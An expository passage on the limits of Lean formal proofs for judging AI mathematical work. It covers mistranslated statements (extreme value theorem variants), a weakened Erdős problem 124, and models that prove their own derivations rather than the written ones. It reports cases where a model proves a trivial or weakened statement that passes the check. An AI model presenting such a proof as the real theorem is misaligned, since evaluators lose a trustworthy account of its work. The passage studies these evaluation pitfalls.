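For mathematics, a program can check the derivation, so no person or model has to judge whether the argument is convincing. Lean is a proof assistant, a program that checks proofs written in an exact formal language. If Lean accepts a complete proof, the formal statement follows from Lean's axioms, unless Lean itself has a bug or the file contains an extra assumption.

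The guarantee covers only the formal statement. Someone first has to translate the problem into Lean, and the check does not catch errors in that translation. *The Faithfulness Gap* (2026) illustrates this with the extreme value theorem, stated as "Every continuous function on a compact set attains its maximum." Here are three possible translations, restated in words.

- **A:** On a non-empty compact set K, a continuous function f has a point x in K such that f(y) ≤ f(x) for every y in K.
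- **B:** The same, without the condition that K is non-empty.
- **C:** The same as A, except that for every y in K there is some x in K with f(y) ≤ f(x).

Lean accepts all three as well-formed statements, but only A is the theorem. B is false, since an empty set has no point x. Nobody can complete a proof of it, so the failure is at least a warning. C is true but trivial, because x can always be y itself. A model can prove it in one line, and the file then contains a verified proof of something that isn't the theorem.

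Errors of this kind occur in practice. *Beyond Correctness* (2026) describes Lean files that compiled even though one defined a key concept as "true", another left out the theorem, and a third stated only half of an equivalence. *Formal Conjectures* (2026) lists subtler causes. For example, subtraction of natural numbers in Lean stops at zero, so 3 − 5 is 0. *AI4SLT* (2026) reports three false statements that survived several rounds of review by an AI system. The system repeatedly failed to finish the proofs and rewrote them until a person found counterexamples.

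The fault can also lie in the original text. In November 2025, Harmonic's Aristotle system produced a Lean proof for Paul Erdős's problem 124. When Nguyễn (2025) asked on the Lean community's forum whether this was a big deal (*Erdos 124 AI Solution*), the mathematician Kevin Buzzard replied that somebody first had to confirm the formal statement. According to Terence Tao, quoted in Mindplex's *Harmonic’s AI Aristotle claims solution to historic math puzzle*, Erdős had left out a key hypothesis, and without it the problem followed from a known result. Aristotle had proved this weaker version.

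Checking the translation into Lean brings back the judgement that Lean was supposed to remove. *FaithSieve* (2026) has a judge model score whether a Lean statement matches the written step. *Beyond Compilation* (2026) uses Lean to prove that two translations of the same problem are equivalent, and requires the proof of each statement to use the other. Without this rule, any two proven theorems would pass, because they imply each other. Even a proper equivalence is only evidence that both translations match the original, since both could contain the same mistake.

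#### Whose derivation did Lean check?

Formal proofs run into the same limit as second solvers. *Navier-Stokes lost in translation* (2026) describes a written proof about the polynomial

x³ − x² − x + 1 = (x − 1)²(x + 1),

in which the root 1 occurs twice and the root −1 once. The written proof got these counts wrong. When a user asked ChatGPT-6 (Astra Ultra) to turn this argument into Lean, the model returned a valid proof with the right counts. In a second test, it received a correct written proof and returned a correct Lean proof that used a different argument. In both cases Lean checked a derivation that the model had just produced, which says nothing about whether the written one was sound or how its author had reached the result.

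A model can also write a valid formal proof without deriving much. Lean's main library, Mathlib, already contains the extreme value theorem, so the model can prove version A by citing it. The evaluator has to decide which known results the proof may use, as with general knowledge in the rainfall task.

The link is closer when the system itself outputs the formal proof. For Erdős problem 728, GPT-5.2 Pro and Aristotle produced a Lean proof, so Lean checked the system's own argument. Sothanaphan (2026) later translated the proof into ordinary mathematics in *Resolution of Erdős Problem #728*. The Lean check doesn't establish whether the system found the argument itself or adapted one from its training data.
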